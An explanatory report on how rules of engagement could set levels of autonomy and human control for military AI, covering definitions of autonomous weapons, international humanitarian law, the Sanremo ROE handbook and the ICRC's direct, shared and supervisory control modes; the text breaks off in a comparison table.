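# Setting levels of autonomy and human control over military AI through rules of engagement

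## Military AI, human control and the proposal to set control by rule

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority that authorise or limit the use of force, the positioning of forces and the use of particular capabilities. Modern armed forces use them widely to turn political aims and legal obligations into instructions for a given operation. In *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, Vestner (2021) suggested that ROE could also set out how commanders and operators monitor and control systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Tobias Vestner heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation for training and policy research. His suggestion draws on ideas from robotics and the law of war.

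Military AI includes much more than weapons. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote and strengthen the law of armed conflict, lists autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. The debate about human control is mostly about the first two, because their software takes part in choosing and attacking targets.

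### How an autonomous system works

An autonomous system runs in a loop. Sensors collect information about the surroundings, control software processes it, and the system acts on the result without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) calls this loop "sense-think-act", though the middle step need not involve anything like thought. In a landmine, that step is a single rule to detonate if the weight on the mine lies between two set values. More elaborate software combines a model of the surroundings with a goal and computes which action serves the goal best. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile whose control system computes the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a predetermined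 target and tracks the target until the missile can attack it.

Software that finds targets has often been simpler than the word "autonomy" suggests. SIPRI described programs that match sensor readings against a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank, the sound of a submarine or the speed of a missile. In 2017 these programs could not learn new signatures once deployed, and machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. That part of SIPRI's account is now dated. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends.

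Some engineers reserve "autonomous" for the more sophisticated systems and call the simpler ones "automated". The ICRC found no clear technical line between the two and uses "autonomous" for both.

A machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. An armed drone may fly and navigate by itself while a person aims and fires the weapon. A gun mounted on a ship cannot move anywhere by itself, but in automatic mode it can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without anyone pressing a trigger. SIPRI found autonomy most often in mobility. Of the 336 mobile systems it examined, 277 could direct their own motion in some way, if only by following coordinates that an operator had entered. SIPRI concluded that studying autonomy as a general attribute of a weapon was "imprecise and potentially misleading", since the relationship between human and machine can differ from function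 to function and can change during a mission. Anyone who wants to regulate a drone's autonomy therefore has to specify which function they mean and at what point in the mission.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The two functions that matter most for the use of force are selecting a target and attacking it, which the ICRC calls the critical functions. Selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It strikes when something in the environment matches its target profile, a general description such as the radar or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.

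An anti-radar loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone. In autonomous mode, it detects radar emissions that match a stored type, moves towards the source and explodes. The ICRC points out that such a weapon can be highly reliable and respond only to the right kind of signal, while its effects remain hard to foresee. The person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

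Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon. Not all governments use this definition. The wording the United States adopted in 2012 is close to the ICRC's, but British doctrine in 2017 reserved the term for systems capable of understanding "higher-level" intent, which would exclude all anti-radar munitions. The disagreement persists, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

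A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. Vestner notes in a later Lieber Institute essay, *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender both use AI to support targeting decisions. The ICRC does not class such tools as autonomous weapons, but the difference can be small. A recognition program that sends its output to an analyst's screen supports a decision. If engineers connect the same program to a weapon so that a match triggers fire, the result is an autonomous weapon. The presence of AI does not determine whether a system is an autonomous weapon, since a landmine selects and attacks its victims without AI, while an advanced AI system may only make recommendations.

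Two widely used phrases describe where the person stands in all this. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a human approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a human stops it. Sentry guns that some countries have placed on their borders are in-the-loop weapons as deployed: they pick out human targets by themselves but need a person's authorisation to fire. Many systems that defend ships and bases against missiles have an on-the-loop mode. The practical difference shows when the operator is distracted, uncertain or too slow. A sentry gun then holds its fire, and the missile defence shoots. (Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation from which SIPRI took these terms, adds a category of weapons "out of the loop", which select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction.)

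The human's role in controlling a weapon is often an adjustable setting. SIPRI found that the defensive systems generally had several modes of engagement, and that users chose the autonomous mode only when an attack would come too fast for people to respond. Someone therefore has to decide which mode to use and when. The ICRC describes the possible arrangements as direct, shared and supervisory control.

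### What armed forces have fielded

As part of its survey, SIPRI tried to count these systems. As of April 2017 its dataset held 381 military systems, both armed and unarmed, finished and in development. In 154 of them, autonomy supported at least part of the targeting process. Of these, 49 could engage targets without the direct involvement of a human operator, and the ICRC accepts those 49 as autonomous weapons under its definition. Another 50 were decision aids for operators, who still decided whether to attack. SIPRI could not establish whether a further 31, mostly air defence systems, engaged targets on their own. The remaining 24 gathered information on targets and were unarmed, with one uncertain case. The sample therefore contained at least 49 autonomous weapons and possibly as many as 80.

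SIPRI acknowledged that its sample was partial. It concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries and left out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because they would have needed a separate study. It also counted types of system, not the number of weapons in service. The number of producers has grown since then. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) that nearly every country with a substantial weapons industry was adding autonomous functions to its products.

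In 2026 the established uses of autonomous weapons are still mainly defensive, and the targets are mainly objects. The ICRC names mines, sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions, close-in weapon systems (which shoot down missiles at short range) and active protection systems (which similarly defend tanks and other armoured vehicles). Apart from mines, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars or warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

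Reports of weapons that select their own targets are harder to assess. Vestner's 2024 essay mentions the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can reportedly select and engage targets by itself, and a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly followed and engaged people in Libya in March 2020 without an operator's direct control. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn. An August working paper by the ICRC (2026) still discussed autonomous weapons against people as a future possibility, using the phrase "if developed". By the ICRC's own description of mines, however, anti-personnel mines have long been such weapons, and the Kargu-2 is another example if the allegation about Libya is correct.

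There is less doubt that militaries are moving toward greater autonomy. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command on a timetable reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. For now, human control exists alongside autonomy, and the photograph published with McAuliffe's article shows a Ukrainian soldier controlling an interceptor drone remotely.

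### The law and the demand for human control

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its duties apply to targeting. The duty of distinction allows the parties to attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilian objects or civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

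People must fulfil these duties themselves and cannot delegate them to a weapon. The ICRC infers that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. This explains much of the interest in limiting where and for how long such weapons operate, and in keeping a person able to intervene.

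Critics of autonomous weapons, along with a number of governments and parliaments, want people to keep what is usually called "meaningful human control". The European Parliament, for instance, adopted a report under which lethal autonomous weapons are lawful only if they are subject to such control. The same demand appears elsewhere in different words. In June 2026, the American senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

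The phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because a person can be present without having any control. The ICRC observes that supervision of an autonomous weapon may only be meaningful if the operator has enough time to choose among the options it presents, override it or switch it off before it fires. Decision-support systems raise a similar worry, since a person may formally approve each target without being able to check it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The phrase does not specify how much time or checking is enough.

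Vestner wrote in 2021 that most publicly available policies say human control over lethal force should be meaningful but do not specify what that means, and that rules of engagement (ROE) and related directives can define it for each mission. Since the need for control varies with the task and the context, the rules could set the level of autonomy for certain types of operation, or for phases of an operation, such as deterrence, open hostilities or stabilisation. They could confine a system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, and require the system to flag unexpected events. They could also limit the operator's authority, so that the operator would have to refer any situation for which the system was not authorised up the chain of command. In 2021 Vestner discussed ROE as one of five military instruments, alongside strategy, doctrine, plans and orders. Vestner's 2024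 essay for the Lieber Institute at West Point is about ROE alone. In it, Vestner again lists direct, shared and supervisory control as forms that a rule could prescribe for specific situations.

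## How rules of engagement are written, authorised and changed

Vestner proposes adding new content to a system that armed forces already use, much of which they keep secret. The United States classifies its standing ROE. NATO sets out its approach in MC 362/1, whose definition of ROE also appears in the alliance's public glossary. That definition, quoted in the Asser Institute's meeting announcement *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024), describes ROE as directives on the "circumstances, conditions, degree, and manner" in which forces may apply force or take actions that might look provocative. "Manner" seems broad enough to include how a person supervises a weapon.

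Secrecy also makes ROE hard to teach. Dennis Mandsager of the US Naval War College found that officers came to international courses either knowing little about ROE or knowing a national set that they could not share. Mandsager therefore worked with three officers from the British, Canadian and Australian forces to write an unclassified set that any state could use. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a training institute in Sanremo, Italy, published the result as the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). The Naval War College's later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2022) similarly guides states and coalitions in developing ROE for training, exercises, war games and operations.

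The rules in the Sanremo handbook are models and do not bind any state. Because states differ in their laws and policies, the handbook includes contradictory options for each state to choose from. It is good evidence of how ROE are built, but weaker evidence of what any particular force has ordered.

### Law, policy and military need

ROE combine what the law allows, what the government wants and what the commander needs for the mission. A government can use ROE to permit its forces to act within international law or to restrict them further, but it cannot release them from that law. Cole and colleagues write that policy direction provides no legal authority for force that the law forbids.

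Governments and commanders often restrict force more than the law requires. Even where the expected harm to civilians would be proportionate, a commander may forbid any attack that would foreseeably damage civilian property or is likely to injure children, or may order troops to disable an objective instead of destroying it. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020) in the US Army's legal handbook explains some of the reasons. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. A restriction can also serve a military purpose by preventing an opponent from feeling threatened and striking in self-defence.

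The eleven-step Sanremo model checklist for attacks shows how permission under the ROE relates to the law. The attacker first checks for authority under the ROE or other orders, then checks whether the objective is on a list of prohibited or restricted targets. Most of the remaining steps are legal tests, including whether the target contributes effectively to enemy military action, whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An attack can pass the first step and still fail any of the others, so a rule that allowed an AI system to engage certain targets would not make any particular engagement lawful.

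Carswell, a former military lawyer who became the ICRC's senior delegate to the American and Canadian armed forces, warns that treaties and customary law are hard to turn into coherent operational guidance. ROE also have to be short, because people must apply them under pressure.

### Numbered rules with blanks

The core of the Sanremo Handbook is a compendium, or menu, of rules. It has groups for broad areas such as self-defence, targeting in armed conflict and air operations. Each group contains numbered series, and each series regulates one activity through lettered rules that range from a ban to a broad permission. In Series 23, for example, rule 23 A prohibits warning shots, 23 B permits them near specified elements, 23 C permits them to enforce specified instructions, and 23 D simply permits them. The drafter picks a letter and fills in the blanks, which the handbook marks with the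 word "SPECIFY". Boddens Hosang (2021), in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations*, notes that the NATO and European Union compendia have similar blanks, marked "DESIG". (Boddens Hosang is a senior legal official at the Dutch defence ministry.)

Series 27 regulates indirect fire, which means fire at a target that the person aiming cannot see. Artillery often works this way. The fire is "observed" if someone can see where the shells land and correct the aim, and "unobserved" if no one can. Rule 27 B reads:

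> Use of unobserved indirect fire is permitted (in the following situations: SPECIFY situations).

The drafter might write in "against enemy artillery positions outside towns". The alternative, rule 27 A, bans unobserved fire, observed indirect fire or both, and the drafter can limit the ban to certain situations, such as populated areas. Under a note to the series, troops may use observed indirect fire unless a rule restricts it, but may use unobserved fire only if a rule authorises it. Permission to use a weapon therefore depends on whether a person can watch its effects, and can vary with the place.

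Series 31 covers how troops must identify a target before using force against it. Rule 31 A requires them to do so "by visual means", which includes binoculars and periscopes. The order said to have been given at Bunker Hill in 1775, not to shoot until the enemy's eyes were visible, set a similar requirement. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter from Georgetown University, describes that order as arguably an early example of rules of engagement. Rule 31 C is more typical of modern drafting. It lists thirteen means of identification, including thermal imaging, acoustic analysis, magnetic signature and the behaviour of the target's track, and the drafter specifies how many of them, or which combination, troops must use. Other rules in the series permit or prohibit relying on information from particular forces or sources.

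The compendium has no series on unmanned or autonomous systems, but some of its rules on mines, which are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, already distinguish between degrees of human control. Rule 92 B permits "armed" naval mines, which explode when preset conditions occur. Rule 92 C permits "controlled" naval mines, which cannot explode until someone sends an arming order. A drafter who issued 92 C without 92 B would be requiring a human decision before the weapon became live. Once armed, a controlled mine works like any other, so a person controls its activation but not each explosion. On land, rule 80 F permits mines that a person detonates by command, and a drafter could issue it while leaving other mines forbidden.

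The US Defense Department requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the applicable ROE, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, an article on a US Navy legal manual revised in 2022. That requirement is only as specific as the rules it refers to. In a monograph on the subject, Deveraux (2026) still identifies the use of lethal autonomous weapons as a gap in US policy.

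### What silence means

Leaving a measure out of the ROE also affects what commanders may do, but the effect depends on the ROE system. Cole and colleagues take what they call a restrictive approach. If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond individual and unit self-defence. Exceptions include observed indirect fire and ordinary rights of navigation.

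American rules are more permissive by default. According to the army's *Rules of Engagement*, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, unless a "supplemental measure" (an addition to the standing rules) restricts it. Subordinate commanders can adopt only restrictive measures. The standing rules generally restrict a smaller class of operations, tactics and weapons, and the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (who heads a major regional or functional command) must adopt a measure to permit them.

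This difference could be large for a new technology. Suppose a force receives a drone with an autonomous attack mode before anyone has written a rule about it. Under the Sanremo approach, the commander would have to ask permission before using the mode. Under the American approach, the commander could use it unless it fell into the restricted class or another policy prevented it.

### Who drafts the rules

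Planners first establish the mission's legal situation, above all whether there is an armed conflict, and take the tasks from the operation order. They then select rules from the compendium. Every set must include a rule on each of individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the rule chosen is a prohibition. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule from Series 20 on the use of force to accomplish it, and in an armed conflict the set also needs rules on military objectives and neutrals. Planners then add the series that suit the environment and the task, and write their own rules, under spare numbers, for anything the compendium lacks. Finally, they check the whole set against the tasks, fill any gaps and seek approval.

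Accounts differ on who drafts ROE. Vestner's essay for the Lieber Institute says that military legal advisers usually write and manage them. Cole and colleagues say that operations or plans staff do the drafting in most forces, with the legal adviser as their principal assistant. They recommend a planning cell that also includes policy advisers and specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyberspace operations. The American chapter also describes heavy participation by lawyers, but says commanders are responsible. The two descriptions may reflect different national practices. Neither description includes anyone who knows how a particular AI system behaves, and a force that wanted rules on AI would presumably have to add such a person.

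National authorities approve rules of engagement, or the governing body of an international organisation does so with its members' agreement. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules.

### Following a rule through the messages

Commanders can ask for changes once an operation is under way. The Sanremo Handbook illustrates the procedure with an invented naval operation, Restore Stability, which enforces United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. The force already has eight rules of engagement. Its commander now faces harassment by warships from a neighbouring country, Bravo, and smugglers who shelter in Bravo's territorial sea.

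The commander sends the commander of the multinational force a request message (ROEREQ) for two new rules. The first, 20 D, would permit force, up to and including deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission. The second would permit entry into Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. No rule in the compendium quite covers this, so the commander writes one and gives it a spare number, 50 F. A request must explain why the commander needs the rules and what would happen without them.

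The superior replies with an authorisation message, or ROEAUTH, which can grant or deny the requested rules. In the sample message, the superior grants 20 D but refuses 50 F because the United Nations Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. (The message once wrongly calls the approved rule 20 C, but a few lines later it gives the full text of 20 D, and the handbook requires such messages to include the full text of each rule.) The refusal is based on a political consideration that a commander at sea might not have known about, rather than on the law or the tactical merits of chasing smugglers.

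The commander of Restore Stability then sends the ships an implementation message (ROEIMP), and they cannot use rule 20 D until they receive it. The commander can use the message to add guidance or restrictions, or to withhold a rule that the superior has granted. Each message also lists all the rules that remain in force, so a captain needs to keep only the latest message.

A requirement for human control could go through the same process. A commander who found that operators had too little time to approve each target could request a different rule, but would have to justify the request. The handbook gives no figure for how long it takes to get an answer.

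### Keeping a decision at a higher level

A superior can include a rule but "retain" it, which means subordinates need approval before they use it. A line of amplification under the rule names the commander who must give that approval. Approval may apply to a single case or to a period, an area or a mission. In Restore Stability, the operation's commander retains the rule on disabling fire, which damages a ship's ability to manoeuvre without sinking it. The commander of the multinational force, one level higher, retains the rule on boarding ships without consent.

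In general, commanders may restrict the rules they receive from higher command, but they cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. American commanders who further restrict rules approved by the Secretary of Defense must notify the Secretary, presumably because too much caution can also harm a mission. Vestner's 2024 essay mentions a cascading letter of authority, which defines who at each level of command may change which parameters.

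Retention would suit a decision such as whether a ship may switch its guns to automatic mode for the night. It would be much less suitable for the decision to fire at an incoming missile, which could arrive before even the quickest call to a superior ended.

### Self-defence

Cole and colleagues distinguish between defending oneself, one's unit, other people and the nation. The right to use force in self-defence arises when someone attacks or shows "hostile intent", the threat of an imminent attack. Signs of hostile intent include aiming a weapon, moving into firing range and pointing targeting radar at a ship, though no checklist is conclusive.

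ROE for a mission generally do not limit the right of self-defence, but states disagree about how the two relate. Some states do not regard self-defence as a matter for ROE at all. Others let commanders restrict it, and their drafters can use rules 10 A and 11 A, which permit self-defence with exceptions that the drafter specifies. American unit commanders may limit self-defence by individuals in their unit, but always keep the right and the obligation to defend the unit itself.

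Rules on defensive autonomous weapons can limit unit self-defence. For example, if a rule forbade the automatic mode of a ship's anti-missile gun, and an attack came too fast for manual fire, the rule would in effect restrict the ship's self-defence. A state that uses rule 11 A could openly write this restriction as an exception to unit self-defence. Under the American rules, a captain could argue that supplemental measures never limit the duty to defend the ship. Drafters of a rule on human control would therefore need to say whether it still applies when the unit is under attack.

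### Different rules in one coalition

ROE are guidance in some states and lawful commands in others. In a multinational force, the same rule about supervising a weapon might therefore be binding for one operator but only guidance for another who uses an identical weapon in a different national contingent.

The content of the rules also differs between states, because they have signed different treaties, interpret shared treaties differently and set their own policies. The Sanremo Handbook suggests recording these differences in a matrix, and gives an example with four nations enforcing an embargo. Nations B and D may fire warning shots, nation A needs permission from higher authority, and nation C may not fire them. Only nation D may board ships. If a crew has made clear that it will resist, nation D may board only when the threat of resistance is low. A coalition commander would consult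 the matrix before deciding which ship to send.

Cole and colleagues advise partners to settle such differences by negotiation rather than permit only what every member allows. Partners who cannot reconcile a difference should at least tell one another about it. American forces follow multinational rules for mission accomplishment if the Secretary of Defense has ordered it. Otherwise, they follow their own standing rules.

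### What reaches the soldier

Most soldiers never see the full ROE and instead receive a card with a simplified version. The Sanremo card for armed conflict opens with the statement that nothing in the ROE limits the right of self-defence. It gives the mission, the circumstances that justify force, the words to use when giving a warning, and the enemy forces and objects that soldiers may attack. Anyone who has to open fire in self-defence must fire only aimed shots, use no more force than necessary and take reasonable precautions not to injure anyone else. The back of the card has a short code of conduct on matters such as treating detainees humanely.

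These cards do not replace training, and Cole and colleagues recommend rehearsing the rules in realistic scenarios. The cards also omit a great deal. Boddens Hosang stresses that their contents differ from the actual ROE, and mentions combat pilots as an exception, since they normally carry a summary of the ROE in their special instructions. Drone operators and the people who supervise targeting software may need something similar. A condition such as "use this mode only in zone B and only with a second person watching" can easily be left out when someone condenses a long annex into a few lines.

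### Targeting directives, tactical directives and the limit on detail

Other orders accompany ROE, such as a targeting directive, which regulates what forces may attack and how they must limit harm. The directive may include a no-strike list of objects they must not attack and a restricted list of objects they may attack only under certain conditions. Under the Sanremo model, planners need a permission from Series 20 for any attack, and must still check the lists once they have it.

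Tactical directives regulate how units conduct certain types of mission, or restrict particular weapons. Boddens Hosang's example is a directive that bans indirect fire without a forward observer. Artillery could then support troops only if those troops could see the target and direct the fire. The law does not require this when the gunners have otherwise met their legal obligations, but a government may want it for political reasons, to reduce civilian harm further. The same ban could also be written as rule 27 A. Whether such a restriction appears in the ROE or in a directive depends partly on national practice.

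ROE are supposed to be limited in how much detail they contain. Cole and colleagues state that ROE do not assign missions or tasks, which operation orders do, and do not give tactical instructions. They leave the tactical use of approved rules to the commander's judgement. The limit is not sharp in practice, since a rule that requires two of thirteen means of identification already partly prescribes how troops do their work. Boddens Hosang draws the line at the operation of the weapon. A directive can prohibit unobserved fire, but it does not explain how the observer should contact the battery or how the gunners should aim. Even so, Boddens Hosang expects that autonomous weapons and cyber operations may eventually require some change from ROE addressed to the operator to ROE written for a specific weapon.

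## The ICRC's direct, shared and supervisory control

The terms "direct", "shared" and "supervisory" control, which Vestner offers to drafters, come from the ICRC's 2019 report on the technical side of human control. In June 2018 the ICRC had invited independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics to Geneva, hoping to learn from civilian machines. The report combines a summary of their discussions with further research, and its conclusions are the ICRC's own. The three terms describe how people work with robots, and the ICRC did not present them as legal categories.

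The ICRC cites the *Springer Handbook of Robotics* and Thomas Sheridan's 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* for its definition of supervisory control. Telerobotics is the operation of robots from a distance, which delays the signals between operator and robot. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so anyone steering a lunar vehicle with a joystick would be reacting to an outdated picture of its position. It is easier to tell the vehicle to drive to a certain rock and then watch it do so. The ICRC notes that civilian operators often use supervisory control in space and deep under the sea, where delays rule out closer control.

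The three modes describe control while a machine is operating. People also exert control earlier, when they design a system and when they activate it for a particular task. The design limits which modes rules of engagement can later require. For example, they cannot require supervision of a weapon that has no means of receiving an order to stop.

### What the person and the machine do

Under direct control, a person operates a function continuously, on the spot or remotely, so that function is not autonomous. A remote operator aiming a weapon needs a current view of the target and its surroundings, and a link good enough to act on that view. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with weapons that people control directly or remotely, where the user chooses the specific target, time and place of the attack at launch, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive. By that description, an operator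 who sends a missile to a chosen building has directly controlled the choice of target, although nobody steers the missile in flight.

Under shared control, a person directly controls some functions and supervises the machine as it performs others. The ICRC's example is an armed drone whose operator remotely controls the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, while the drone may fly and navigate by itself. The aim is to combine human awareness and judgement with the machine's speed and accuracy in specific actions. Each also partly compensates for the other's weaknesses. People tire, suffer stress and can monitor only a limited amount at once, and machines have uncertain sensors and a limited capacity for decisions. A drone operator needs detailed information about the target to aim, and enough information about the flight to notice problems.

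Under supervisory control, the machine performs a task autonomously while a person watches and can give it instructions or take back control. The person may be able to intervene both at what the ICRC calls the control level, which concerns specific functions, and at the planning level, which concerns more general goals. For instance, the supervisor of a ship's anti-missile gun might cancel one engagement or narrow the sector in which the gun may engage targets.

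Supervisory control depends more than direct control on knowing how the system will behave and how its surroundings will develop, because supervisors have to judge when and how they will need to intervene while there is still time to do so. The ICRC calls this "predictive control". It is feasible only where the surroundings are fairly predictable, as they are for most existing autonomous weapons, which perform specific tasks in highly constrained environments.

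Military and civilian operators use supervisory control for different reasons. Civilian operators supervise a seabed robot because the communications link is slow, and the robot's work can often wait for the next instruction. Military operators supervise missile defences because attacks come too fast for direct control, but that speed also leaves the supervisor little time to intervene.

### Why "shared control" needs a list of functions

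Direct control and supervisory control describe how a person and a machine run one function. Shared control describes how they divide several functions between them, so it is not a midpoint between the other two. Each of those functions then has its own mode. In the ICRC's drone example, targeting is under direct control and flight may be under supervisory control.

Suppose a rule of engagement permits an armed drone "under shared control". One crew selects and attacks targets themselves and supervises the drone as it navigates. Another crew flies the drone by hand and supervises its software as it selects and attacks targets. Both crews comply, since in each case a person directly controls some functions and supervises the rest. But only the second drone is an autonomous weapon. The rule leaves open the most important question, whether software may select and attack targets, unless the drafter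 specifies which functions a person must control directly.

Requiring direct control without specifying which functions it covers is less risky than requiring shared control that way, because a reader would probably take direct control to cover every function. That might be needlessly strict about navigation, but it would not let the machine choose targets. "Shared control" has no similarly cautious interpretation.

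"Target selection" may be too broad a term, since it covers several steps. Software could search an area and detect vehicles while a person identifies them. A rule that assigns "selection" to the operator could be read as either forbidding or allowing this arrangement. A drafter who cares most about identification would do better to name that step explicitly.

The functions may also be spread over several systems. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, proposes treating the software "kill chain" as a weapon system itself. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If software in a headquarters picks the targets and a pilot then attacks them, the aircraft's weapons are under direct control, but a rule that covers only the aircraft does not apply to the step where the software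 did most of the selecting.

Finally, the division of functions between human and weapon can change while the weapon looks the same. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. A rule that only authorises a model of drone could then permit something its drafter never considered, but a rule that names the functions would still apply.

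### How the ICRC ranks the modes

The ICRC found no universal model of the best way for people to work with autonomous systems, since the right form of control depends on the task, the environment and the time available. For weapons, it concluded that the most effective way to deal with the unpredictability of autonomous targeting is to keep the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets under direct human control, whether the rest of the weapon is under direct or shared control. Shared control therefore ranks no lower than direct control if a person selects and attacks the targets, but it loses its advantage if the machine does so, even when the crew controls other functions by hand.

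This preference rests on a distinction between reliability and predictability. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended. Predictability in the broad sense means knowing what will result from using the system in particular circumstances, while in the narrow sense it means knowing how the system works. An anti-radar loitering munition can be predictable in the narrow sense but not in the broad one. Machine learning can make a system less predictable in the narrow sense, because users often cannot tell how the software reached its output. Direct control of the critical functions addresses the cause of unpredictability in the broad sense, because a person chooses the target, the time and the place.

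The argument is sound but limited, because it rests mostly on how the modes work. The ICRC did not compare the results of attacks carried out under each mode. A tired operator with direct control can still misidentify a target, and the ICRC's own list of human limitations gives reasons to expect such mistakes. Direct control is also too slow to stop a missile, even though it is more predictable. But people know more about what they are about to attack under direct control than under the other modes, which is a strong reason to prefer it when there is time to use it.

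Where the critical functions are autonomous, supervisory control works only if the operator understands the situation, has enough time before the weapon fires and has a working means of intervening. The ICRC suggested designing weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave time for intervention or authorisation before starting an attack. That safeguard would suit a drone searching for parked vehicles much better than a gun defending a ship, because a delay would do the drone's crew little harm but could lead to the loss of the ship. The ICRC considered supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate, an "absolute minimum" for autonomous weapons, but added that even this is not a complete solution.

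### When the machine proposes and a person approves

The modes are hardest to apply when a machine proposes a target and a person must approve it. Border sentry guns work this way, as does a targeting program that gives an analyst several possible targets.

The sentry gun could be classed as shared control, with the operator supervising target selection and directly controlling the decision to attack. The ICRC's ranking suggests that it is under supervisory control instead. The ICRC lists selecting and approving "one of several options proposed by the system" among the things an operator might have time to do under supervisory control, which puts approval in the same mode as overriding the machine or switching it off. Yet by the ICRC's definition, a weapon that cannot attack without human authorisation is not an autonomous weapon, and elsewhere in the 2019 report the ICRC describes systems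 as decision support if they recognise targets and leave the decision to an operator.

The ICRC discusses supervisory control under the heading "human-on-the-loop", although a person who must approve an attack is usually said to be in the loop. One reader could therefore take a rule requiring "supervisory control of target engagement" to mean that the weapon holds its fire until someone approves, and another could take it to mean that the weapon fires unless someone objects.

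The safest approach is to state whether the weapon fires or holds its fire if the operator does nothing, instead of relying on the label. This makes clear whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it, and what the weapon does if the communications link fails.

The ICRC's modes of control do not distinguish how carefully an operator checks a target before approving an attack. An operator who studies the camera picture and checks for civilians before authorising fire does much of the work of identification, while one who presses a button each time a box appears around a figure does not, although both are in the loop.

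### Sharkey's levels and the American categories

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield drew on the same research into supervisory control, but paid more attention to the operator's thinking. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, recast the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as a series of levels of supervisory control. The term is broader here than in the ICRC's report because Sharkey's scale also includes the case in which a person does all the deliberating. As chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Sharkey wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which sets out five levels with an assessment of each.

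The judgements depend on a distinction in psychology between automatic and deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning is quick and suits routine tasks, but it also leads people to suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour what they have been led to believe and ignore missing evidence. In one of Sharkey's examples, an observer mistakes a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Deliberative reasoning could catch the mistake, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. Sharkey therefore asks whether each arrangement gives the operator a real opportunity to deliberate.

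The American categories come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. Tan warns that people routinely confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

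The three classifications correspond only roughly, because the ICRC's modes apply to functions, Sharkey's levels to how an attack comes about, and the American categories to whole weapon systems.

| How the attack comes about | ICRC mode (2019) | Sharkey's level and verdict | US category (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a target before starting the attack | Direct control of the critical functions, alone or within shared control | 1: ideal | Semi-autonomous, if the weapon then guides itself to the target |
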